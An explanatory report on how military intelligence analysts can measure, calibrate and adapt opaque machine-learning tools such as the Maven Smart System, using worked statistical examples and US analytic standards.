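# How military intelligence analysts can judge, calibrate and adapt opaque analytic tools

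## What the tools are and why their workings are hidden

Military intelligence analysts turn collected material, such as satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and written reports, into judgments that commanders and officials act on. Since the late 2010s, machine-learning software has done a growing share of the initial review of that material. Some programs detect objects in imagery, and others rank incoming reports by relevance. Newer ones summarise documents or draft text with large language models, which learn to produce prose from very large collections of writing. Contractors build most of this software. These tools are called opaque because the analyst can see what goes in and what comes out, but cannot see, or cannot follow, how one leads to the other.

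Analysts use such tools anyway because they have more data than they can review themselves. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its satellites' imagery. The remark appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At that scale, nobody would look at most images without the software, so whatever it misses will probably go unnoticed.

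### From sensor to screen

Between the collected data and the analyst's screen lies a chain of steps, the pipeline. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, divide it into data, models and products. A finer division shows better where mistakes come in. Suppose that a missile launcher, a truck about ten metres long, stands at the edge of a wood with a fuel lorry on the road nearby, and that a satellite passes overhead. (The case is invented, and the steps are typical of imagery software in general.)

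The sensor comes first. If each pixel covers half a metre of ground, the launcher appears as a smudge about twenty pixels long and five wide. Shadow or a camouflage net may hide half of it, and no later step can recover what was hidden. The analyst can see this by opening the image.

Preprocessing software then corrects the image for viewing angle and terrain, adjusts the contrast, often shrinks the picture, and cuts it into tiles small enough for the detection model. An error in the terrain correction can put a truck on the wrong side of the road, and a tile edge can split the truck between two tiles. The analyst usually sees none of these steps. Her screen may show the full-resolution original, in which case she is judging the model's output against a better image than the model received.

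The detection model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose settings engineers fixed by fitting them to labelled images. It produces candidate boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. It can only choose from a fixed list of classes, so if this type of launcher isn't on the list, the model labels it as something else or misses it. Mistakes by the people who labelled the training images also carry over into the model's output. A clean-up step then deletes boxes that overlap heavily with another box, which removes duplicates but sometimes leaves a single box for two vehicles parked side by side.

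The tool shows only detections that score above a threshold somebody has set. Suppose that threshold is 0.5, and the model gives the half-hidden launcher a score of 0.46 and mislabels the fuel lorry as a launcher with a score of 0.71. The tool then shows the lorry but not the real launcher. On the screen, the launcher's location looks the same as an empty field.

In the fusion step, software links the detection to other data by place and time. A radio intercept from a missile unit is plotted near the lorry, and the software links the two, although the intercept's location is accurate only to a kilometre or so. The false detection now appears to have a second source. Fusion can also count one vehicle twice because two sensors detected it, or treat two reports based on the same image as independent confirmation. The analyst sees the combined record but often not the rule used to combine it.

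The display can also hide information from the analyst. In the Pentagon's Maven system, as CSIS describes it, potential targets in satellite or drone feeds appear inside a yellow box on the user's screen. CSIS mentions a label but no score. If a tool shows no score, an analyst can't tell from the box whether a detection scored 0.51 or 0.99. A symbol can also stay on a map after the lorry it marks in the image has driven off.

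In the last step, the analyst opens the image and confirms or rejects the box. If she knows fuel lorries, she may well catch the mistake, although the label and the linked intercept have already pointed her towards the wrong answer. She won't catch the missed launcher, because nothing directs her to that part of the wood.

Text tools have a similar chain of steps, but fewer of the links between them are visible. A search step selects documents, a language model writes a summary, and the analyst reads it. A report the search missed corresponds to the missed launcher, and a garbled or invented statement corresponds to the lorry. Most summaries carry no score, and an invented sentence reads as smoothly as a true one.

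### The terms for measuring error

The lorry and the launcher are examples of the two basic kinds of error. *Precision* is the share of a tool's alarms that are correct, so false alarms like the lorry lower it. *Recall* is the share of real objects that the tool finds, which falls when it misses one, as it did the launcher. Analysts who check alarms get a sense of precision through their ordinary work. Recall is harder to judge because someone has to search where the tool raised no alarm. Changing the *threshold*, the score above which a tool shows an output, usually improves one measure and worsens the other. Lowering it to 0.4 would have shown the launcher, but also more lorries.

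Precision also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the target is in the data. If the same detector scans a missile base and then a thousand square kilometres of farmland, a much larger share of its alarms will be false over the farmland. A precision figure from a contractor's brochure therefore means little unless the buyer knows how many real targets the test images contained.

The *confidence score* looks like a probability but may not be one. Many models rank outputs sensibly, so that an output scored 0.9 is right more often than one scored 0.6, but the scores are too high or too low as probabilities. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches observed frequency. If a tool is well calibrated, outputs marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. A well-calibrated tool can still be of little use, for instance if it gives every output a score near the base rate.

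These measurements hold for the data used to make them. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data engineers used to build or test a model and the data it processes in use. Snow on the ground, a new satellite or a change in an adversary's camouflage netting can be enough to cause it. Military work is unusually exposed to shift because an adversary has every reason to create it. The tool seldom displays a warning when shift occurs, and it continues to produce boxes with scores.

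### The Maven Smart System

The main current example of such a tool is the Maven Smart System (MSS), the US military's AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, has been the main industrial partner since soon after that. CSIS explains that "Maven" covers several lines of work, including software for automatic target recognition, and that MSS is the platform where users see the results.

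Several organisations build the Maven Smart System (MSS). Palantir supplies the platform and integrates the parts. Under a division of labour from 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery for US intelligence, took charge of the geospatial work and produced computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and managed the text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered all oversight of MSS into that office. Other companies' software also runs on the platform. Defense News' *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) reports that Palantir, when it won a $480 million contract that year, said it would integrate other firms' AI into Maven. A Marine Corps message from October 2026 describes MSS as a commercial platform that the government owns and a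 contractor operates, with data and interfaces belonging to the Defense Department. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* reports the message, citing the trade outlet DefenseScoop. An analyst who wants to know why a box appeared on an image may therefore have to ask three or four parties.

US Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 distinct data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whom CSIS cites. Industry sources say the number has grown considerably since. The sources include drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. Defense officials put the text alone at about 6 million pages a day, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). MSS has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's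 everything app* (Croxton, 2026). That saves analysts a lot of copying between screens, but it may also take away the separate systems they could once use to check a doubtful output.

The newest count of Maven users comes from James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary for research and engineering. On 22 September 2026 he said that about 50,000 people had used the system in January and that more than 100,000 were now using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The "roughly 80,000" in the CSIS explainer is an extrapolation from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. Terrill reports that some 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit, and since 1 October a new licence has given every Marine command access. None of these counts separates intelligence analysts from planners and logisticians, so the number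 of people who rely on Maven for analysis remains unknown.

Computer vision models near the start of this pipeline find and label objects in imagery. Palantir's language-model layer, near the end, lets users question the data in ordinary English. According to Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed, one tool works on documents that users upload, another provides interactive assistants, and a third lets people without programming skills build functions. Anthropic's Claude has been the underlying model, although the Pentagon has ordered its removal. A former Maven technology chief at NGA told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns across time. This arrangement makes mistakes harder to trace, because a mislabelled lorry may reach the analyst as a clause in a paragraph about launcher movements, with no image beside it and no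 box to click on.

Military staff also build some of the software themselves. *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that data specialists on the operations floor of US Transportation Command built about 33 applications inside Maven in two weeks during the 2026 war with Iran. The article relies on what the specialists' chief told DefenseScoop and does not confirm it independently. One application picked out and summarised State Department cables likely to affect the command's work. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise a day of aircraft and cargo movements, which had taken four to five people hours. About half of the tools are still in use. The builders had 24 hours to produce a first version, which left little time to check how often a summary omitted an important cable. Officers who use such tools but did not build them can find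 them as opaque as Palantir's.

### Three causes of opacity

People who call a tool a "black box" may mean any of three problems, and solving one does little to solve the others.

Complexity hides a tool's workings without anyone intending it. A modern detection model contains millions of adjustable numbers, a large language model billions, and no person can follow an image or a sentence through them. Even if the contractor handed over every line of code and every number, neither the analyst nor the contractor's engineers would know why the lorry scored 0.71. The remedies are technical: testing how the tool behaves on known cases, estimating which parts of the input drove an output, or using a simpler model where the task allows one. However, the explanations these estimates provide can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without identifying what actually drove the output.

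Under commercial secrecy, the contractor knows which images went into training and which conditions they covered, but chooses to withhold this information to protect its commercial interests. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that intelligence professionals must understand the training data, biases, confidence levels and failure modes of the algorithms they rely on. It concedes that this conflicts with companies' wish to protect their intellectual property, and calls for new arrangements for sharing such knowledge but describes none. The practical remedy is to require disclosure by contract, ideally agreed before the sale. The disclosure need not include source code. Blasch and colleagues point to short standard documents, such as datasheets that describe the training data and model cards that state what a model is for. Knowing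 that the training images came almost entirely from desert would help an analyst in northern Europe more than the code would. Contractors that keep a tool's workings secret often also prevent users from changing it. In *The ABCs of AI-Enabled Intelligence Analysis*, Cruickshank (2020) complains about "black-box" software that users cannot retrain.

Classification can hide the test results even when the government holds them. The secrecy has a sound reason, because an adversary who knew the conditions under which a detector fails could use them to hide from it. But the analyst may not see the results either if they sit on another network or in a compartment she cannot access. Somebody with authority over classification has to release the results at the classification level where people use the tool, or approve a shorter statement, such as a warning that recall drops in snow, that leaves out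 the sensitive detail. Better explanation methods and better contracts do not solve this problem.

Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), bears on all three causes of opacity. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive provides for minimum standards for documenting training data, both for AI that agencies buy and for AI that they build. It also requires agencies to audit their AI periodically, in a form that their own personnel can review and verify, and to enter each model, with exemptions, in a central registry open to the intelligence community. If agencies carried all of this out, much of the commercial secrecy and some of the classification problem would go away, but the complexity would remain. The rules may also change, since ODNI was working on a further policy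 framework to speed up AI adoption in March 2026, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026).

In practice, these causes combine. A program office may obtain the rights to the training data but store the data where the analyst cannot access it. Even with access, she cannot tell from the data why the tool gave the lorry a score of 0.71.

### What Directive 203 requires of the analyst

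A tool's opacity matters partly because US intelligence analysts have to do more than pass on what it displays. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine tradecraft standards for every analytic product of the US intelligence community, including its military members. The director reapproved them in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. Five of these standards bear directly on opaque tools.

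An intelligence product should identify the sources and methods behind its judgments and describe what affects their quality, including accuracy, completeness, age, possible deception and technical aspects of collection. An analyst can say how a human informant got his information and whether his earlier reports held up, but for the yellow box she can name only the program. A separate standard, reported by ExecutiveGov, covers how agencies cite commercial data and AI-backed services, but a citation doesn't give a tool's error rate.

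The directive assigns numerical ranges to words of uncertainty. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" means 80 to 95%, and five more bands cover the rest of the scale from 1 to 99%. It separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgment, which depends on such things as the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's grasp of the topic. Analysts may not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence. A tool's confidence score is a likelihood only if the tool is calibrated, and it is not confidence in the directive's sense because it does not reflect an assessment of the sources. An analyst who reports a score of 0.85 as "very likely" has assumed the tool is calibrated, and one who reports it as "high confidence" has mistaken the score for a judgment about the evidence.

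A product should identify and assess plausible alternative explanations, especially where the uncertainty is large. The detection model may well have computed a score for "fuel lorry" too, but a display that shows only the highest-scoring label hides that alternative from the analyst.

The directive requires analysts to make the most accurate judgments that the available information allows, and to state them clearly enough that someone can later check them against events. It also requires them not to avoid difficult judgments to lower the risk of being wrong. If an opaque tool is often right, an analyst who distrusts it therefore cannot satisfy the directive simply by ignoring the tool.

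Another standard requires products to keep underlying information distinct from assumptions and judgments. This may be the most awkward standard to apply, because a box labeled "launcher" on an image looks like part of the information in the image, but the label is a judgment made by a program.

Blasch and colleagues, who worked at the Air Force's research office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency, proposed grading AI tools on the same nine standards. Each standard is scored from 0, if the tool provides nothing to meet it, to 3, if the tool meets it. A summariser does well at separating information from judgment if it links each summary to the reports behind it, and poorly on alternatives if it offers a single reading of noisy data. Their worked examples are hypothetical, and the scorecard mostly measures how well a tool documents and expresses its output,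 so a tool could score highly and still miss half the launchers.

Under Directive 505, personnel remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and ODNI requires that they be able to review, challenge and reject the AI's recommendations. The right to reject an output is useful only if analysts can tell which outputs to reject. British analysts face much the same difficulty. They work under the common analytical standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a Cabinet Office post, whose "probability yardstick" likewise attaches percentages to words such as "likely".

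That leaves an analyst with three tasks, all possible to some degree from outside the tool. She has to judge its performance by finding out how often its alarms are false and how much it misses in her own region and season. She has to calibrate her confidence in it by learning how often results scored 0.7 have been right, so that she can express that confidence in the directive's terms. And when snow falls or the adversary buys new netting, she has to adapt the tool by moving a threshold, if the software lets her, or by having someone with the necessary access retrain the model. A retrained model makes different errors, so the old error record no longer applies and she has to judge and calibrate again.

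## Estimating a tool's errors and calibrating its confidence from its outputs

An analyst can estimate a tool's errors from its outputs, the truth about a sample of cases and some arithmetic, without access to the model. The truth is usually the hardest of these to get. In intelligence work, analysts learn it late or never, and they often have to establish it from the same image that the tool has already marked.

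The calculations below use one invented example, in which the launcher detector from the previous section searches 10,000 image tiles of farmland and forest. Fifty of the tiles hold one launcher each. The tool either flags a tile or doesn't.

### Errors at two thresholds

At its delivered threshold, the tool finds 45 of the 50 launchers (90% recall) and flags 199 of the 9,950 empty tiles (a 2% false-alarm rate). A stricter threshold lowers recall to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 0.2%.

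| | Delivered threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Launchers missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 199 | about 20 |
| Precision | 18% | 64% |
| Accuracy (share of all tiles classed correctly) | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the rates for launchers and for empty tiles) | 94% | 85% |

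The precision is so low at the delivered threshold because launchers are rare here. Around a missile base where one tile in ten held a launcher, the same tool at the same threshold would give 900 true alarms and 180 false ones, a precision of 83%.

Which threshold is better depends on which of the last three rows is used. Accuracy is the least useful of the three, because a program that never flagged anything would score 99.5% and beat the tool as delivered. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021) points out that accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and that in practice the rarer class tends to be the one that matters. Any single measure implies a judgment of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, so a buyer who picks a measure makes that judgment, even without thinking about it.

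When a tool draws boxes, somebody also has to decide how closely a box must fit to count as correct. ArcGIS Pro's *How the Compute Accuracy For Object Detection tool works*, a help page for mapping software, describes the usual rule. The software divides the area shared by the tool's box and the reference box by the total area the two cover, and counts the tool's box as correct if the ratio reaches a chosen limit. For long, thin objects, a small sideways offset can lower this ratio sharply. The launcher was about 20 pixels long and 5 wide, so a box of the right size placed two pixels to one side shares 60 pixels out of 140, a ratio of 0.43. With a limit of 0.5, the software records one false alarm and one miss, although the box would have led any analyst to the right vehicle. The same page defines average precision, which summarises performance across all levels of recall. It is useful for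 comparing models, but it doesn't give the error rates at the threshold in use.

### Setting the threshold

The delivered threshold finds 10 more launchers than the stricter one but adds 179 false alarms, about 18 for each extra launcher. If each check takes two minutes, the false alarms take about six hours to check, or 36 minutes per extra launcher. The delivered threshold is worth using if missing a launcher is worse than spending 36 minutes on false alarms.

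The same reasoning gives a general rule. If a tile holds a launcher with probability p, the tool should flag it when p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The threshold is therefore:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should flag any tile whose probability of containing a target is above about 2%. This rule works only if the tool's score is a calibrated probability and someone is allowed to change the threshold.

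Ish and colleagues doubt that such cost models suit intelligence. In their example of a missile-warning system, a false alarm disrupts a base's routine and a miss may kill people, and nobody can measure the two harms in the same units. They propose instead to estimate how many useful items an analyst will find in the time she has, an approach they developed at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute.

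Ish and colleagues first sort AI systems by how their output is used. *Evaluation support* assesses the intelligence process itself, for instance by checking which priorities the reporting covers. *Automated analysis* transforms data without supervision, for instance by translating and summarising intercepts. *Information prioritisation* directs an analyst to items worth reading, and *collection support* directs sensors. One product may do several of these jobs. For evaluation support and automated analysis, the harm from an error depends on how a wrong judgment affects later decisions, which is very hard to measure. A buyer can compare the tool with the people now doing the work, but Ish and colleagues warn that the two may make different errors even if their error rates are equal. People might struggle with dark images, for example, and the machine with crowded ones. At the same error rate,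 a tool that covers far more material than people did will also raise more false alarms in total.

Prioritisation is easier to measure, because a false alarm costs reading time and a miss leaves a useful item unread. Their model assumes that more items arrive than the analyst can read and that each is either useful or not. She reads the marked items first, then the unmarked ones, choosing at random within each group. Let N be the number of items, r the share that is useful, M the number she reads, R the recall, and S the specificity, which is the share of useless items the tool leaves unmarked. The share of items marked is:

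λ = R × r + (1 − S) × (1 − r)

The precision is R × r ÷ λ. While she still has marked items to read (M ≤ λN), she can expect to find:

M × precision

Once she has read them all, she has found R × r × N useful items and continues at a much lower rate:

R × r × N + (M − λN) × (1 − R) × r ÷ (1 − λ)

For the launcher detector, the equations give these results:

| Tiles the analyst can open | Found at delivered threshold | Found at stricter threshold |
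|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 | 35 |
| 190 | 35 | 35 |
| 244 | 45 | 35 |

An analyst with time for fewer than about 190 tiles does better with the stricter threshold, and one with more time does better with the looser one. The tool's value therefore depends on how people use it as well as on its accuracy. In the RAND example, an analyst receives 10,000 images a day, of which 10 are useful, and can open 100. Without help she finds one useful image every ten days. A system with 98% accuracy and 62% recall raises that to three a day, while one with 99% accuracy and 10% recall raises it to one a day.

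Ish and colleagues also show that, under a mild condition on how recall grows, the best threshold is the one at which the tool marks exactly as many items as the analyst can read. If the section loses half its staff, the best threshold changes even though the tool hasn't. An analyst whose display sorts items by score gets much the same benefit by reading from the top until her time runs out.

The model is deliberately simple. It treats each report as either useful or useless, though real reports vary in usefulness, and it ignores the fact that analysts can often tell at a glance that an item is worthless. The paper acknowledges both limits and adds that the model fits warning systems badly because warnings don't arrive in batches. The paper's performance curves come from a classifier trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora. The general shape of those curves probably carries over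 to intelligence work, but the percentages don't.

### Looking for what the tool missed

So far the example has depended on somebody knowing that there are 50 launchers. The analyst knows only that the tool raised 244 alarms and, after checking them all, that 45 were correct. Her record of alarms would be the same whether the 9,756 unflagged tiles held 5 launchers or 500.

Opening unflagged tiles at random puts only a loose limit on the number of missed launchers unless the sample is large. Suppose she opens 300 and finds no launchers. She can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged tiles contain one. (When none are found, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tiles opened.) But 1% of 9,756 tiles is almost 100 launchers, and if the tool had missed that many, its recall would be about 32% rather than 90%. She can't tell from this sample which figure is right.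 If recall were 90%, only 5 launchers would be left in the unflagged tiles, and a sample of 300 would miss them all about 86% of the time. To rule out ten or more misses with the same confidence, she would have to open about 2,500 tiles, a quarter of the area, and find no launchers.

If the tool stores scores for tiles below the threshold, she can find missed launchers faster by checking mostly the tiles that scored just under it. The half-hidden launcher in the previous section scored 0.46 against a threshold of 0.5, so a search of tiles scored between 0.3 and 0.5 would have found it quickly. She still needs to check some random tiles with the lowest scores, because a launcher of a type the model hasn't learned may score close to zero.

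The analyst can also take launchers she knows about from other sources, such as intercepts or ground photographs, and count how many the tool flagged. If it flagged 16 of 20, the estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56 to 94%. She learns much more per hour this way than by checking random tiles. But the launchers that other sources have found may be the least well hidden, in which case the estimate will be too high.

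### When the truth is late, missing or borrowed from the tool

Each of these estimates requires someone to determine what was really there. Suppose the analyst's section checked 200 detections with scores near 0.9. It confirmed 130, rejected 40 and left 30 unresolved because the vehicle had gone before a second satellite passed. The true share of launchers among the 200 could be anywhere from 65% to 80%. Counting every unresolved case as wrong may understate the tool's accuracy. Dropping those cases assumes they resemble the rest, but vehicles that leave quickly may well differ from those that stay.

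Confirmations that depend on the tool are more dangerous, because they leave no gap in the record. An analyst who opens a tile and finds a box labelled "launcher" with a score of 0.9 sees the tool's answer before she judges the image. If she accepts every real launcher but also accepts one false box in five, 130 confirmations out of 200 boxes correspond to only about 112 real launchers. The log would show 65% of the boxes as correct, when the true share is 56%. To avoid this, a colleague can check a sample with the boxes and scores removed and some unflagged tiles mixed in, preferably using better imagery or another source, because a second look at the same blurred image mostly repeats the first.

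Sample size matters too. For 130 out of 200, the 95% interval is:

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200)

This interval runs from about 58 to 72%, entirely within the range that Directive 203 calls "likely". With 13 out of 20, it would run from 44 to 86% and give little basis for choosing a word. The formula treats the detections as independent, so 200 images of the same 20 parked vehicles provide much less evidence than 200 independent detections. Splitting the record by season, region and vehicle type also raises the chance that at least one estimate is off. Ish and colleagues calculate that with ten types of tank and a 95% interval for each, the chance that at least one true value lies outside its interval may be as high as 40%.

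### Comparing scores with outcomes

The 200 detections near 0.9 come from a larger log. Suppose the section collected the log last year around army garrisons, where about one tile in fifty held a launcher. Suppose also that the analyst takes 400 checked detections from it at three score levels.

| Score | Detections checked | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.5 | 100 | 16 | 16% |
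| about 0.7 | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| about 0.9 | 200 | 130 | 65% |

A *reliability diagram* plots such a table, with each group's average score on the horizontal axis and the share confirmed on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal mean perfect calibration. *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (2021) explains that points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high, or overconfident, and points above it mean they are too low. All three points here lie well below the diagonal. The same diagram works for any number attached to an output, including a percentage that a language model writes in its answer.

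*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure. *Can We Trust You?* (2019), on object detectors for self-driving cars, gives it as the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |s − f|

Here n is the number of detections in a group, N the total, s the average score and f the share confirmed. For the log this gives 0.25 × 0.34 + 0.25 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.31. Because groups are weighted by size, a large group can hide a bad error in a small one. Drawing the groups differently can also change the result.

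The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each score p and its outcome y, which is 1 for a launcher and 0 for anything else:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. The log's Brier score is 0.30, which is poor, because ignoring the image and giving every detection the overall confirmation rate of 44.5% would result in 0.25. Giving every detection the same 44.5% would also result in an ECE of zero, because 44.5% of the detections are launchers, but it would be useless for deciding which tile to open. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks methods of correcting scores by how much they improve the Brier score, and reports ECE only as a diagnostic.

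For a detector, these calibration measures cover only the boxes the tool drew, so a perfectly calibrated detector can still miss most of the launchers. The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) notes that researchers compare a detector's confidence with its precision because ordinary accuracy doesn't carry over to detection. Calibration can also vary within an image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that calibration error grows towards the image boundary, which matters when software cuts every scene into tiles. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) found a bias that depends on object size. An analyst with enough checked cases should draw separate calibration diagrams for small vehicles and for boxes near tile edges.

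### Correcting the scores

Once she has a log, the analyst can translate the tool's scores into better ones without changing the tool. The simplest translation is a lookup table: report 65% wherever the display shows about 0.9. *Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve instead, which also covers the scores in between. It turns the score s into log-odds, z = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), and then calculates:

corrected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

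Software finds the values of a and b that best fit the logged outcomes. For the invented log, a is about 1.03 and b is about −1.64. The formula then turns 0.9 into 0.65, 0.7 into 0.32 and 0.5 into 0.16, and the Brier score falls from 0.30 to 0.20.

*Temperature scaling* divides z by a single number, T. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found it surprisingly effective on most of the image and document datasets they tried. But it always leaves a yes-or-no score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a tool whose scores of 0.5 are right only 16% of the time. Platt scaling can, because it uses a second number.

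Berta and colleagues compared dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, using only each model's output probabilities. An outside user is in roughly the same position if the tool displays its scores. On yes-or-no tasks, Platt scaling on log-odds was among the three best methods. Across 13 image experiments, fewer than one in five correction methods did worse than the uncorrected scores. But on older models for tabular data, no method consistently improved on the original scores, and methods that sort scores into groups often lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) while making the predictions worse overall. A correction therefore needs to be tested on cases that were not used to fit it.

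It also needs labelled data. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) puts the usual requirement at 20 to 50% of the size of the training set, and warns that this much may not exist. A curve defined by two numbers needs far less. In the example, 400 detections are enough to estimate *a* to within about 0.25 either way, which is precise enough to choose between "likely" and "very likely".

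### Moving to an area with a different base rate

The tool in the example may not have been badly calibrated when it left the contractor. Suppose that the contractor calibrated it on test images in which one tile in ten held a launcher, so that a score of 0.9 really meant 90%. Where launchers are rarer, the same score means less, and the correction uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence:

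new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

A score of 0.9 is odds of 9. The 10% base rate in the contractor's images gives prior odds of 0.111, and the 0.5% base rate in the 10,000-tile search gives prior odds of 0.00503. The new odds are 9 × 0.00503 ÷ 0.111, or 0.41, which is a probability of about 0.29. An output that analysts could call "very likely" on the contractor's images is therefore more likely wrong than right in the search.

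At the garrisons, where the base rate was 2%, the formula predicts that scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 will be right 62, 30 and 16% of the time. In the log, they were right 65, 32 and 16% of the time, so the change in base rate accounts for nearly all of the apparent overconfidence. The Platt fit supports this. A change in base rate multiplies the odds by a constant, which changes b but leaves a at 1, and the fitted a was 1.03. An a far from 1 would have meant that something besides the base rate had changed.

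The correction assumes that launchers and empty tiles look as they did before and only their proportions have changed, which statisticians call *label shift*. A different correction exists for *covariate shift*, in which the mix of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image does not. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats the two as separate hypotheses that need separate tests. In the field, both assumptions can fail together, for instance after snow or a change of camouflage. A move from desert to farmland brings combine harvesters and grain trailers, which may get high scores that the contractor's desert images never produced.

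The correction also requires the new base rate, and how many launchers are out there is often what the analyst is trying to find out. She can try to work back from the share of tiles flagged:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example this is (0.0244 − 0.02) ÷ (0.9 − 0.02), or 0.5%, which is correct. But if the false-alarm rate on this terrain were 2.2%, the same 244 alarms would imply 27 launchers instead of 50, and at 2.44% they would imply none. If the base rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%, the probability behind a score of 0.9 runs from about 8% to 62%, and the analyst should report that range, which is safer than a single estimate from the middle.

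### When the images themselves change

When objects or backgrounds look different from those in the old data, no formula based on that data can guarantee the scores, and a correction fitted to it may do harm. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three recent image models and three older ones on ordinary photographs and on 97 altered or unusual sets of them. The recent models were underconfident on ordinary photographs. Temperature scaling corrected this well, and cut the ECE of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But at the highest level of image corruption, the same kind of correction left the ECE of another recent model, EVA, 0.034 higher than it was without correction. Difficult images lower a model's accuracy faster than its confidence. An underconfident model can absorb some of that difference before it becomes overconfident, but the correction had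 removed this margin.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as new scanners, new locations and different patient populations. For single models, adding irrelevant pictures (close-ups of textures) to the calibration data, at about a tenth of its size, helped most. This improved calibration on changed images but often worsened it on familiar ones. Methods designed for changed conditions did not reliably beat simple ones. When the researchers averaged several models, the texture pictures often made calibration worse.

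Both studies tested models that label whole images, whereas Maven's vision models find objects within them. There is less evidence about such detectors. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) concludes that trained detectors typically don't assess their own uncertainty reliably, and *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues) finds fault with the usual ways of measuring it. Hekler and colleagues also found that results from web photographs carried over poorly to medical images, so there is little reason to expect them to hold for radar or satellite images. An analyst who suspects that conditions have changed has to check fresh cases from the new conditions, even if she can check only 50. Following RAND's advice to re-evaluate and retune regularly would make these checks routine.

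### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* sets limits on error without assuming that a tool's scores are probabilities. Suppose an analyst wants the tool to flag at least 90% of launchers. She runs it on 99 tiles that hold known launchers, sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest. If the next launcher is drawn in the same way as those 99, its score is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10%. This holds regardless of how the model works, even if its scores are badly calibrated.

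The method can also produce sets of labels. For each of, say, 200 checked vehicles, the analyst notes the score that the tool gave to the correct label. She then finds the level that about 90% of these scores reach. For a new vehicle, the display lists every label that reaches that level. The fuel lorry in the previous section might appear as "launcher or fuel lorry" instead of "launcher, 0.71", which would give the analyst the alternative that she should consider under Directive 203. The software has to show the scores of all the labels, not only the highest.

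The guarantee is an average over all cases. If four launchers in five stand in the open and the tool flags 98% of those, it can flag only 58% of the ones under trees and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee is also an average over the calibration samples the analyst might have drawn. To give a guarantee for the particular sample in hand, *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has to assume that all cases are independent and come from the same distribution. The ordinary guarantee requires only *exchangeability*, meaning that the old and new cases could have come in any order without changing the probabilities. Snow or new netting breaks exchangeability, and the threshold based on the 99 old launchers then carries no guarantee for the next one.

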